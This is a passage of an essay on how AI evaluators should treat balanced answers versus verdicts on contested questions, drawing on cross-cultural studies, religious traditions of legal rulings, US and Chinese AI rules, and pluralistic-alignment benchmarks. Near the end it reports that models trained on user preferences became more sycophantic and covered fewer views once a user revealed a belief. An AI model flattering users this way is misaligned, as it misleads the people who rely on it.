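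Another experiment used pairs of research findings that seemed to contradict each other, on topics such as smoking and weight or whether the climate was warming. The 238 undergraduates, in Michigan and Beijing, read either one finding from each pair or both. Americans who read both believed the more plausible finding more strongly than those who read it alone. Chinese students who read both believed the more plausible finding less and the less plausible one more.

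Peng and Nisbett consider both reactions mistaken. Evidence against a claim shouldn't make anyone more confident in it, and a weak claim shouldn't become more credible because it appears next to a stronger one. The second mistake, which the Chinese students made, is the one that critics of false balance worry about. If it is common among Chinese readers, a two-sided answer on a settled question would mislead them more than it misleads Americans.

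Other researchers dispute how general these differences are. Mercier (2011), in *On the Universality of Argumentative Reasoning*, suggests that the Chinese students may have sympathised with the mother because they respect family obligations, and favoured schoolwork because they value academic success. Neither explanation requires a special attitude to contradiction. Mercier also cites work in which Japanese participants, when directly contradicted, favoured their own position just as French ones did. Mercier, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?*, found that Chinese and French participants behaved similarly in three further experiments.

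On the other side, *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction* (2010), a review of a decade of research, concludes that many studies have replicated and extended the original finding. *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change* (Setionago, 2026) reports on a newer meta-analysis of 139 studies, covering 23,629 people in 28 countries. South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and Hong Kong scored highest. But the questionnaire measures how far people see themselves as contradictory and changeable, not how they judge a dispute between other people. Most participants were urban university students, and the data included little from Africa or South Asia. Peng also co-wrote both the review and the meta-analysis, while Mercier led the failed replication, so both sides have a stake in the dispute.

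In the meta-analysis, a country's score was unrelated to its collectivism, meaning how far people put the group before the individual. Whoever is right about the experiments, a developer therefore can't assume that users in a collectivist society will welcome two-sided answers, or that they will dislike them.

### The doctrine of the mean

Peng and Nisbett connect the Chinese preference for compromise with the doctrine of the mean, a Confucian ideal of moderation. It is named after the *Zhongyong*, a short classic traditionally attributed to Confucius's grandson. In one passage, Confucius praises the legendary ruler Shun, who liked to question people, took hold of the two extremes in what they told him, and used the middle between them to decide how to govern.

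The Confucian mean depends on circumstances and isn't always the halfway point. The philosopher Mencius criticized Zimo, who took a position between the egoist Yang Zhu and Mozi, who taught equal concern for everyone. Mencius thought Zimo was closer to the truth than the other two, but objected that holding to the middle without weighing the circumstances is another way of holding to one extreme. Confucius was harsher about the respectable villager who tries to please everyone, and called him a "thief of virtue". A hedged answer written to avoid offence would deserve much the same criticism.

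Suppose someone tells a model: "My widowed mother wants me to move home and look after her. I want to keep my job in another city. Which of us is right?" Three invented replies show how the middle way differs from withholding judgment.

| Kind of reply | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Balanced | Some people think children owe their parents care in person, because their parents once gave it to them. Others think a good parent wouldn't ask a child to give up a career. Both views have thoughtful defenders. |
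| Middle way | You are each partly right. Keep the job, but come home every month, pay for help on the other days, and agree to look at it again in a year. |
| Ruling | You have a duty to make sure she is cared for, and it comes before your career. You may fulfil it by paying someone else. |

The middle way gives both people something, but it is still a definite recommendation. The mother could reply that monthly visits are not enough, whereas the balanced answer contains no recommendation for her to reject. An evaluator that rewards answers for withholding a verdict would mark down both the middle way and the ruling. A person looking for a compromise might mark down the balanced answer because it doesn't propose one. So even if Peng and Nisbett are right, their results don't show that Chinese raters would like balanced answers more than American raters would.

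### Asking someone qualified

In some religious traditions, a person unsure how to act asks an expert for a ruling. A Muslim may ask a mufti, a jurist qualified to give opinions, who replies with a fatwa. Unlike a judge's decision, a fatwa isn't legally binding, and the person can ask another mufti. A Jew may write to a rabbi, whose written reply is called a responsum. Rabbis cite earlier responsa much as lawyers cite precedents.

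Some Islamic jurists thought a mufti should not answer a question merely by describing the disagreement over it. Yahya al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century Syrian jurist, advised muftis not to reply only that scholars differ or that there are two opinions. He thought this was no answer, because the questioner wants to know what to do. The mufti should state the stronger opinion, and one who doesn't know which is stronger should wait until it becomes clear or decline to answer. Al-Nawawi in effect ranked a ruling first, a refusal second and a balanced answer last, which is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's rubric for contested political questions.

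Jurists in this tradition knew that they disagreed. Sunni Islam recognises four main schools of law as legitimate, and many books compare their positions. Averroes, a judge as well as a philosopher, wrote one that sets out the schools' opinions on each question and explains why they differ. Law students could learn from such a book, but someone with a decision to make would go to a mufti.

Jewish law also preserves its disagreements. The Mishnah, a legal collection from around 200 CE, records minority opinions beside the majority's, and one reason it gives is that a later court may want to rely on them. In the Talmud, a heavenly voice settles a long dispute between the schools of Hillel and Shammai by declaring that both schools' teachings are the words of the living God, but that the law follows Hillel's. The Talmud explains that Hillel's school earned this by being kind and modest, and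 by teaching Shammai's opinions before its own.

Hillel's school presented the opposing view fairly and still gave a ruling. Someone raised in this tradition could value how fairly a balanced answer describes the disagreement but object that it gives no verdict. Asking raters only to compare a balanced answer with a one-sided one can't reveal this. They would also need to see an answer that explains both positions fairly and then chooses one.

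A believer may prefer that the model report what recognised authorities have ruled rather than issue its own ruling. Such a report could still be definite. If a Muslim who follows the Hanafi school asks whether a certain food is allowed, the model can answer clearly, without ruling on the question itself, by saying "the Hanafi school permits it".

### When neutrality helps the stronger side

Others want a verdict because they think neutrality between unequal parties helps the stronger one. The Latin American Catholics who developed liberation theology in the 1960s and 1970s held that the Church should take the side of the poor. In their view, a Church that stays out of a conflict between landowners and landless labourers leaves the landowners in control and lends them its moral standing.

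South African theologians applied a similar argument to apartheid in the *Kairos Document* of 1985. They criticised churches that treated reconciliation as the remedy for every conflict. They wrote that it makes sense to hear both sides and look for a compromise when two people have misunderstood each other, but that in some conflicts one side is right and the other wrong, and one side is an armed oppressor while the other is defenceless. Staying neutral then allows the oppression to continue and so tacitly supports it, they argued. Archbishop Desmond Tutu said that if an elephant is standing on a mouse's tail, the mouse won't appreciate a bystander's neutrality.

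This is a reason to reject balance on particular questions, and it is compatible with liberal politics. Tutu wanted equal rights and free elections. A secular liberal who refuses to weigh the case for racial segregation against the case for equality reasons in much the same way.

The argument that a balanced answer abandons the weak depends on knowing which side is stronger and which is right. The answers are clear for apartheid. On abortion, one person thinks of a pregnant woman facing the power of the state, and another of a foetus that can't speak for itself. Both can make the argument, but they would demand opposite verdicts. The weaker side also isn't always right. Catholics disagreed among themselves, too. In 1984 the Vatican's doctrinal office criticised some versions of liberation theology for making truth depend on taking a side in the class struggle.

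Neutrality can also help the weak. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which avoids taking sides in political disputes, visited political prisoners on Robben Island, and Nelson Mandela later credited its visits with improving conditions. An organisation that had publicly condemned the government might not have been allowed in. A model that stays neutral could likewise keep the trust of users who would stop listening if it took a side. But the Red Cross used its access to help prisoners, and the theologians could fairly ask how a model would use its users' trust.

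### Two governments' requirements

Governments have started to set their own standards. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under the first, "truth-seeking", models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", models should be nonpartisan tools, and developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into their answers unless the user asks for or can readily see those judgments. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into contracts and to update their procurement policies by March 2026.

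China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, equality and freedom. The measures also ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms national unity. A technical document of February 2024 explains how companies should test for compliance, and a national standard on the same security requirements took effect in November 2025.

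Under the 2024 document, companies have to prepare at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second, which includes questions about China's political system, history and culture. A company therefore can't pass with a model that refuses every political question. The model has to discuss many political subjects within the permitted limits.

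| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Language models that federal agencies buy | Generative AI services offered to the public |
| Stated standard | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Core socialist values |
| Political position named in the rule | Diversity, equity and inclusion, as an example of a dogma not to favour | The socialist system, which content must not undermine |
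| Refusals | No target rate in the order | A minimum rate for some questions and a maximum for others |

The American order uses the language of neutrality, but its list of ideas that count as ideology includes critical race theory and the concept of systemic racism, and no comparable ideas from the right. Whether racism is systemic in American mortgage lending, for example, is partly a factual question. If the evidence showed that it was, an honest answer would satisfy the first principle but might appear to break the second. The order has much narrower consequences than the Chinese measures, because a company that ignores it loses federal customers but can still serve everyone else.

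The Chinese measures dictate the answer to some questions but not to most disputes. A model can't present Taiwan's independence as one reasonable option among several, but it can give a balanced answer, a compromise or a ruling to the person whose mother wants them to move home. Neither government's rules are good evidence of what its people want. The Chinese students in Peng and Nisbett's experiments tended towards compromise, while their government requires firmness on matters it considers essential. In the surveys of news audiences, many people under one-party or authoritarian rule said they wanted impartial reporting.

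### What a hedge can mean

The comparison so far has assumed that raters can tell when an answer withholds judgment. They may disagree about this, because the same cautious words can mean different things. Suppose an adviser says, "Perhaps your mother has a point." The table lists three things the adviser might mean and, for each, what would lead the adviser to drop the "perhaps."

| Reason for the hedge | What the adviser thinks | When the adviser would drop it |
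|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Your mother is right | When speaking privately to someone else |
| Uncertainty | Your mother may be right, depending on how ill she is | After learning more about her health |
| Respect for disagreement | Reasonable people judge such duties differently | Probably never, since new facts wouldn't settle it |

Only in the last case does the hedge express anything like the liberal-procedural norm. In the first, it softens a verdict that the listener is supposed to hear. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, whose theory of politeness dates from the 1970s and 1980s, describe hedges as a way of not imposing on the listener. Japanese speakers, for example, often decline a request by saying it would be "a little difficult", which other Japanese speakers usually understand as a no. Someone who took the words literally would think the request was still open.

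A fatwa often ends with "God knows best", even when the ruling is definite. The phrase expresses humility before God and doesn't mean that the questioner should make up their own mind. An evaluator that counted such phrases as hedging would misread the answer.

How often people choose the middle of a survey's rating scale also varies by culture. In a 1995 paper, Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson compared how high-school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States used seven-point scales. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often, and the Americans chose the extremes more often than any other group. Within each country, students who endorsed individualism more strongly used the midpoint less. These differences were small and didn't change how the countries' average ratings compared.

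A student who picks the midpoint of a scale may have no opinion, have mixed feelings or not want to stand out, and the same is true of someone rating AI answers. If Japanese raters gave balanced answers an average of 4 out of 7 and one-sided answers 3.5, while American raters gave them 5 and 3, the difference might come from how the two groups use the scale. Asking each person to choose between two answers avoids much of this problem, which is one reason to define the evaluator gap by choices rather than scores.

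### Does the language of the prompt change the model?

If models took on the habits of the language they were working in, an evaluator might apply a suitable standard in each country without anyone planning it. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found some evidence that models do this. They gave GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, the same psychological tests in English and Chinese, and collected 100 responses per language for each test.

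Both models' answers put more weight on relationships and context in Chinese than in English. In Chinese, the models chose circles that overlapped more to represent a person and that person's family or colleagues, and they more often explained behaviour by the situation than by personality. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* reports that GPT tended to choose an insurance slogan about "your family's future" in Chinese and "your future" in English. Telling the models in English to answer as an average person living in China had much the same effect as asking in Chinese.

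Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, reports that models prompted in Chinese gave significantly more answers that depended on context, and more ranges of scores instead of single numbers. These were replies to psychological tests, so it isn't clear that the models would also hedge more in Chinese about abortion or the death penalty.

The main findings may not hold for other models. In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) ran adapted versions of the tests on eight newer models and found almost no overall effect of language. Each of their four main experiments used 30 to 60 items. A few models changed on particular tasks, but none consistently. Lu and colleagues hadn't released their test items, so these weren't exact replications. Sun and Wang also asked the models to justify every answer, which might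 have reduced the effect of language. Their experiments mostly compared ratings and choices, so the result about context-dependent answers was largely not tested.

Other evidence suggests that language matters for some questions. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, GPT-4o rated its likelihood of recommending a therapist to a friend with symptoms of depression at 81 on average when the key message was in English and 72 when it was in Chinese. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that models answered surveys about morals and values more like Americans than like Chinese people, but the difference shrank when the models answered in Chinese. The effect of language probably depends on the model and the task, and a developer can't rely on it to adapt an evaluator to a culture.

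### An audit of personal advice

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, studied advice instead of test answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave an unhappy one. The prompts covered ten countries, sometimes in the local language and sometimes with the sentence "I am from [country]." Two LLM judges scored each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with figures from the World Values Survey.

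On average, the advice scored 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figures. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Only for Japan was the advice less individualist than the survey figures, by 0.43 points, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes of Japan in the training data.

The survey figures are too doubtful to support gaps of a particular size. The question numbers listed in the audit appear to belong to other questions. In that wave of the survey, question 71, which the audit uses for deference to authority, is about confidence in the government, and question 75, which it uses for women's careers, is about confidence in universities. The scaling also made at least part of Japan's negative gap unavoidable. Japan's figure is 5.00, the top of the scale, for four of the ten dilemmas, so no advice on those four could have scored as more individualist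 than the survey. Nigeria's figure is 1.00 for the two marriage dilemmas, so its gap there couldn't be negative.

The judges' scores can be interpreted without the survey. Advice to Americans averaged 4.23, while advice to Indians averaged between 2.93 and 3.15, close to the midpoint that the judges' instructions call "balanced". Most other countries' averages lay between 3.5 and 4.3. So the models leaned towards individualism in most places but changed their advice a good deal for India. This conclusion needs some caution, because the judges were told which country the person came from and may have scored similar advice differently for that reason. The two judges' scores also correlated at only 0.58.

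"Balanced" in these instructions also means something different from a balanced answer. Advice to leave the marriage but keep supporting both families might score 3 even though it gives a clear verdict. Advice that sets out each option and tells the person to follow their own values might score 5, because it puts the individual in charge. If so, rewarding answers that leave the decision to the user would raise the individualism score, and the user's family might well see such answers as taking a side.

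Lu and colleagues and Jeripity Venkata studied models as writers, and did not test what models reward as judges. Radharapu and colleagues showed that models can be neutral as writers and still take sides as judges. The audit used LLM judges only to place the advice on a scale, not to choose the better advice. To learn whether an evaluator's standard changes with language, a researcher could translate the same balanced and one-sided answers into several languages, check the translations with native speakers, and see whether the evaluator's choices change.

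Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, give a reason to distrust instructions that tell an evaluator to judge as, for example, a Korean would. They put 600 questions about personal relationships to eight models, which answered either in one of 12 languages other than English or in English while posing as a native speaker of that language. When posing as native speakers, the models used warmer words but paid less attention to the other person's feelings, and they recommended confrontation more often. Won and Hu stress that neither method is evidence about real speakers, so finding out which comes closer to Korean expectations would require asking Koreans.

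## What could evaluators reward instead of one standard of balance?

A developer who asks people what they want still has to turn their replies into a score. The developer could reward answers that opposing sides both accept, or answers that cover many views. Other options are to apply different standards to different types of question, tailor evaluators to particular groups or individuals, or let the public write the rubrics.

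### Equal approval from opposing sides

Stray and colleagues present maximum equal approval as a definition of neutrality, but a developer could also train a model towards it. The evaluator would estimate how much each side of a dispute approves of an answer, and the reward could be the lower of the two estimates:

$$r(x,y) = \min\big(s_1(x,y),\, s_2(x,y)\big)$$

Based on the average scores in their American survey, balanced answers would get a reward of 0.68, Claude's ordinary answers 0.64, and one-sided answers less than 0.5. A model couldn't raise its reward by pleasing only the side that already liked its answer more.

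The rule doesn't mention balance and works for more than two groups. A developer could divide people by whether they want a verdict as well as by their view of abortion, then score each answer by its lowest approval among the four resulting groups. Balanced answers would lose their advantage if people who want a verdict disliked them enough. The developer would use the ratings to decide whether balance is the right kind of answer, whereas a developer using a rubric like OpenAI's assumes that it is.

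*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a cheaper method that needs no approval ratings from either side. An AI judge places each answer on a five-point scale between a left-leaning and a right-leaning reference point for the topic, and the midpoint gets the highest reward. The judge also scores helpfulness, and an unhelpful answer gets no reward however balanced its framing, which discourages empty hedging. The trained model was more consistent in both tone and helpfulness than every frontier model in the comparison. But the method depends on where the judge places the middle, and the judges in *PoliticsBench* placed a supposedly balanced answer left of centre.

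Human ratings avoid that problem, but they are scarce. The American survey collected about 19 sets of ratings for each of its 1,600 answers, or fewer than ten per side. Training produces many thousands of new answers that nobody has rated. Stray and colleagues suggest simulating survey respondents, after checking the simulation against real respondents.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well simulated users stand in for real ones. They brought back 530 participants in the PRISM study, from 52 countries, to compare four models, and had GPT-4o play each participant in a parallel experiment. On average, the simulated users' preferences among the four models matched people's almost perfectly. But even when GPT-4o could read a participant's own conversations, it identified their favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings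 and rankings gave the same favourite 69% of the time.

This is fairly encouraging, because equal approval requires group averages. However, these averages covered thousands of conversations, while a training reward has to be accurate for one answer to one question. Training also tends to steer a model toward the answers that a simulation overrates. A developer could catch such errors by regularly showing a sample of new answers to real people on each side.

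### Coverage of every reasonable view

A balanced answer often presents two positions, but many disputes have more. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the term "Overton pluralism" for when a model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society finds acceptable at a given time.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this idea into a measure called the OvertonScore. Their 1,208 American participants each took three of 60 questions. They wrote down their own view, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4 out of 5. For a question $x$ with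 the set of viewpoints $W(x)$:

$$\text{Coverage}(x) = \frac{\text{number of viewpoints in } W(x) \text{ that the answer covers}}{|W(x)|}$$

The OvertonScore is the average coverage over all questions.

On gun control, participants fell into six groups by viewpoint. Suppose an answer covers only the view that laws should be stricter, which 61% held, and a mixed position, which 5% held. Its coverage is $2/6 = 0.33$, or 0.66 if each viewpoint is weighted by the share of participants who held it. An answer that covered only the other four views would score 0.67 unweighted and about 0.34 weighted, so the choice of weighting can determine which answer scores higher.

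The models, all now superseded, scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Even when Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it, the score was only 0.69. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on the political questions, although it was the second most slanted model in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study. Less slanted answers tended to have lower coverage, with a correlation of −0.41. That correlation could easily be chance if it comes from just eight models, but an answer can seem neutral because it leaves views out.

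Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether an LLM judge could replace the human ratings. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's scores and people's, but they replaced one model's human ratings at a time, so most of the scores in each ranking were still human. Ranking all eight models by the judge's published scores on the political questions gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking, mainly because the judge put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and people put it seventh. The judge also needed each person's written view and examples of their other ratings, so a new question would still require a new survey.

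In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models with a reward for covering a set of reference views. When that was the only reward for content, the answers kept getting longer because the models padded them to match more views. Adding a smaller reward for making each view distinct stopped this. One three-billion-parameter model scored 27 for matching the reference views when it was simply asked for several perspectives, and 47 after training. On a benchmark adapted from the OvertonScore study, it improved only from 0.33 to 0.36. One likely reason is that a language model wrote the reference views used in training and people only reviewed them, so the models mostly learned to list the views another model would list.

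Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable. Poole-Dayan and colleagues adopt a definition that counts a view as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or if large parts of the population would agree with it. In a country where many people believe that vaccines cause autism, that belief would qualify because it is popular, even though the evidence doesn't support it, and presenting it as reasonable would be false balance. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a model can appear more pluralistic just by adding views that nobody supports. It also raises the possibility of using a different set of reference views for each group.

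In the OvertonScore study, participants' votes determined which views counted, and no developer drew up a list. This is a good reply to the charge that companies choose the views, but it makes the score depend on who takes part. A survey on same-sex relationships might find several accepting groups in one country and several condemning groups in another. An evaluator built on one country's survey would give no credit for presenting a view found only in the other's.

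Stray and colleagues object that adding another view to an answer never lowers its coverage, though it can reduce the answer's approval among other groups and make it harder to read. Coverage also does little for people who want a verdict. They may agree that the answer represents their view but still not get a verdict.

### Different standards for different questions

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) treat neutrality as depending on both the request and the answer. The team is from Forum AI, which builds evaluations of AI models. They interviewed senior experts in fields such as journalism, foreign policy and law, who converged on a flowchart in which a grader sorts the request by type and then applies the rules for that type.

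| Request | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Asks the model to argue for one side | Make the argument; refusing is a failure of neutrality |
| Contains a false premise or a pejorative framing | Correct it without overcorrecting |
| Asks what somebody should do | Present the positions evenly, without steering |
| Open-ended, so that an answer may appeal to "nuance" | Back the appeal with real complexity, and don't use it to cover a one-sided answer |

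The rules also penalize treating strong and weak evidence as equal. An evaluator that followed the rules could reward balance on whether the death penalty is just but penalize false balance on whether it deters murder. The hedged sample answer on the death penalty would probably fail the rule on nuance.

Two experts who hadn't written the rules applied them separately to about 160 test cases. Their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The team had set a minimum of 0.67, and the confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.83. An AI judge matched the experts' final verdicts with an F1 score of 0.86, a measure out of 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses.

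These results show that trained people can apply the rules fairly consistently and that a model can imitate them, but not that people outside the panel would accept the rules, which closely follow the editorial norms of government agencies and major news organisations. For questions about what somebody should do, the flowchart requires even presentation without steering, so it keeps the liberal-procedural norm for exactly the questions on which people dispute it. When experts disagree deeply about a case, a larger group considers it and decides by majority if it can't agree.

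Goldfarb and colleagues don't claim that their definitions are the only or best ones, and they leave open whether another panel would have set different standards. Another panel could keep the flowchart and change some of its rules. A panel of Islamic jurists, for example, might keep the rules on false premises but replace the one on "should" questions with something like al-Nawawi's requirement to state the stronger opinion. Repeating the procedure with panels from several countries would show which rules the panels share.

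People can also disagree about how to sort the requests. One question in the survey by Stray and colleagues was "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" A grader could treat it as a request to argue that affirmative action isn't racist, as a loaded question that needs correcting, or as a question about what governments should do. Each reading would lead to a different standard, and people's politics will probably affect which reading they choose.

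### Evaluators for particular groups or persons

If people want different kinds of answers, a developer could train an evaluator for each group on that group's ratings. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* calls a model "steerable" if it can faithfully adopt a given perspective. Two studies suggest what group-specific or personal training would do, although in most of their experiments the researchers trained models directly on people's preferences, without a separate evaluator.

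In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings of answers to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. The models differed in the expected qualities, but only by about 3 to 5 percentage points. For example, models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic answers than those trained on men's.

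People within each group disagreed a great deal about toxicity, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. An evaluator that learned "what conservatives want" would therefore be wrong about many conservatives. The dissenters may also have the most at stake, as a gay teenager would in a devout community whose evaluator has learned to reward condemnation of homosexuality.

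How a developer combines ratings also matters. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, compared with 0.229 for the average rating and 0.158 for the majority's verdict. Using only unanimous ratings reduced it by just 0.039, but raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, which left little training data. Comparing the average with the majority verdict is more informative, and suggests that discarding minority ratings loses useful information. The study measured toxicity, so the results might differ for ratings of balance.

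Kirk and colleagues tested evaluation based on each person's own preferences. They trained one version of a small Llama model on the pooled preferences of PRISM participants. Another version also learned a separate profile for each person from that person's earlier ratings. A third approach gave a model without this training a written description of the user. Participants talked to all the models without knowing which was which.

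| Model | Chosen as best after one answer | Rating out of 100, compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on preferences, with a personal profile | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on a varied population, and the personal profile added only about 1.5 points. Descriptions made results worse, and those that gave only demographic facts such as age and gender did worst, partly because they led to shorter answers. These results are a reason not to infer from someone's country or religion whether they want a verdict.

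Both trained models also became more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale scored by an AI grader, and participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic answers. How firmly an answer took a position had no measurable effect on ratings once the analysis accounted for other traits. Some participants may have liked firm answers while others disliked them, so that the effects canceled out in the average.

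The most serious objection to personal evaluators on contested questions is that they may reward flattery. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer of the differing views once a user had revealed a belief. Rewarding models for that user's approval would probably make this worse. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) scores group-steered models on whether they validate users, avoid directness and accept users' framing. Its human annotators found it hard to tell an answer that merely accepted someone's account from one that also adopted their framing. An evaluator might therefore struggle to penalize flattery without also penalizing sympathy.

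Personal evaluators could also leave people relying on separate sources of information, without the shared ones that Stray and colleagues want to preserve. They accept that some AI models may be built for advocacy, as long as a number of widely used models remain broadly trusted. They also mention research on mediators who succeed despite being openly close to one party, so people might trust a model that declares a viewpoint they oppose.

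A developer could reduce both dangers by letting users choose the form of an answer but not its conclusion. One user could ask for the arguments on each side, and another for the ruling of a named school of law. The evaluator would hold both answers to the same standard of accuracy and penalize an answer that misreported the school's ruling or hid disagreements within the school. This would also help dissenters, since a Muslim user who wanted a survey of opinions could ask for one.

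Participants in PRISM-X seem open to methods that rely on their stated preferences and explicit judgements, which they rated 74 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from personal data or behaviour. Their preferences also appear fairly stable. When shown what they had written about ideal AI behaviour two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

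### Rubrics written by the public

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI let the public write grading criteria. After ranking the answers in the company's 19-country survey, participants rated six possible criteria for a good answer to each prompt. Ratings ran from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). Each participant could also add criteria, which only that participant rated. After cleaning, the dataset held about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

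CoVal has two versions. CoVal-full keeps every usable criterion, including ones that conflict. If criterion $i$ has a mean rating $\bar r_i$ from $n_i$ people, an answer that meets it gains

$$\bar r_i \times n_i^{1/4}.$$

The answer's score is the sum of these contributions divided by the highest possible sum. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but only slightly, since sixteen times as many raters double the contribution.

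For CoVal-core, a language model and human reviewers rewrite the criteria so that all are positive, merge duplicates, and keep up to four highly rated, compatible ones. An answer's score is the share of these criteria it meets.

One prompt asked whether universal basic income would help the American economy. In CoVal-full, participants on average favoured presenting arguments for and against so that users could reach their own conclusion. They also favoured an answer that gives both positives and negatives "in order to come to its conclusion", which appears to let the model reach one. CoVal-core kept thorough pros and cons "to let the user form their own conclusion", but the merging removed the idea that the model might weigh the evidence and reach a conclusion itself.

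An invented example shows how the arithmetic treats a minority. Sixteen people rate the criterion "take a clear stance". Twelve rate it −6 and four rate it +8. The mean is

$$\frac{12 \times (-6) + 4 \times 8}{16} = \frac{-40}{16} = -2.5,$$

and since $16^{1/4} = 2$, the contribution is −5. An answer that takes a clear stance therefore loses five points. Each of the four people cares more about the criterion than any of the twelve do, but their strong wish ends up counting against the answer they want.

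The result would be very different if each group had rated the criterion separately.

| Who rates "take a clear stance" | Mean rating | Fourth root of the number of raters | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sixteen | −2.5 | 2.00 | −5.0 |
| Only the twelve | −6 | 1.86 | −11.2 |
| Only the four | +8 | 1.41 | +11.3 |

If the groups were scored separately, their scores would almost exactly cancel out. Pooling them into one mean turns a disagreement into a mild preference for withholding a verdict, which training would then reinforce in every answer. The mean reflects strength of feeling as well as the number of people on each side, so the majority doesn't always prevail. With these ratings, a minority of seven out of sixteen would make the contribution positive. A minority of four would have to rate the criterion above +18 to do the same, but the scale stops at +10.

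The criteria participants added can upset this result. If one of the four also wrote "give a definite verdict" and rated it +8, that criterion would contribute the full +8 because nobody else rated it, more than cancelling the −5. Any of the twelve could do the same with "stay neutral". Writing criteria was optional, so CoVal-full gives extra influence to people who wrote them. CoVal-core removes much of this effect by merging similar criteria, but it also hides what the minority wanted. On the basic income prompt, an answer that argued for one side and met the other three core criteria would score 0.75, while a balanced answer that met all four would score 1.

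The dominant norm isn't always balance. In another prompt, a parent wanted help talking to a child about the family's "beliefs on being gay". One core criterion requires a neutral tone without personal opinions, and another requires the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional beliefs would see a conflict between these, though many people would not. Two GPT-5 models each received full marks on both criteria, although their suggested scripts left a blank for what the family believes. The grader evidently interpreted "affirm" loosely, so even a written rubric leaves much to the evaluator's interpretation.

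Hitzig and colleagues validated the scores with 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, using 140 of the prompts. People preferred the answer with the higher CoVal score a little over 60% of the time. When the team combined everyone's rankings, CoVal-full put 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd, and CoVal-core 76%. Better agreement with the combined rankings is expected, because the scores are built from averages. The new answers were all based on the one the original crowd had ranked highest. If that answer was balanced, its rewrites probably were too, which would have left people who wanted a verdict without an answer that gave one.

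Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They write that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants, and that any single score for a prompt on which participants disagree encodes a particular compromise. They also warn that training on the scores could produce checklist-like answers, and they regard CoVal mainly as a tool for research and diagnosis. Their best reply to the charge of majority rule is that anyone can see the criteria and ratings and recalculate the scores with different weights. A reward model trained on rankings alone could contain the same preference for balance, but no one could point to it.

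One possible recalculation would score each criterion separately for each group of people who agree with each other, as the OvertonScore does with viewpoints, and then use the lowest group's score, as equal approval would. Another would give no weight to a criterion that large groups rate in opposite directions. In the invented example, the evaluator would then ignore whether an answer took a stance and judge its evidence and relevance instead. The model would probably go on taking stances or giving balanced answers about as often as it did before.
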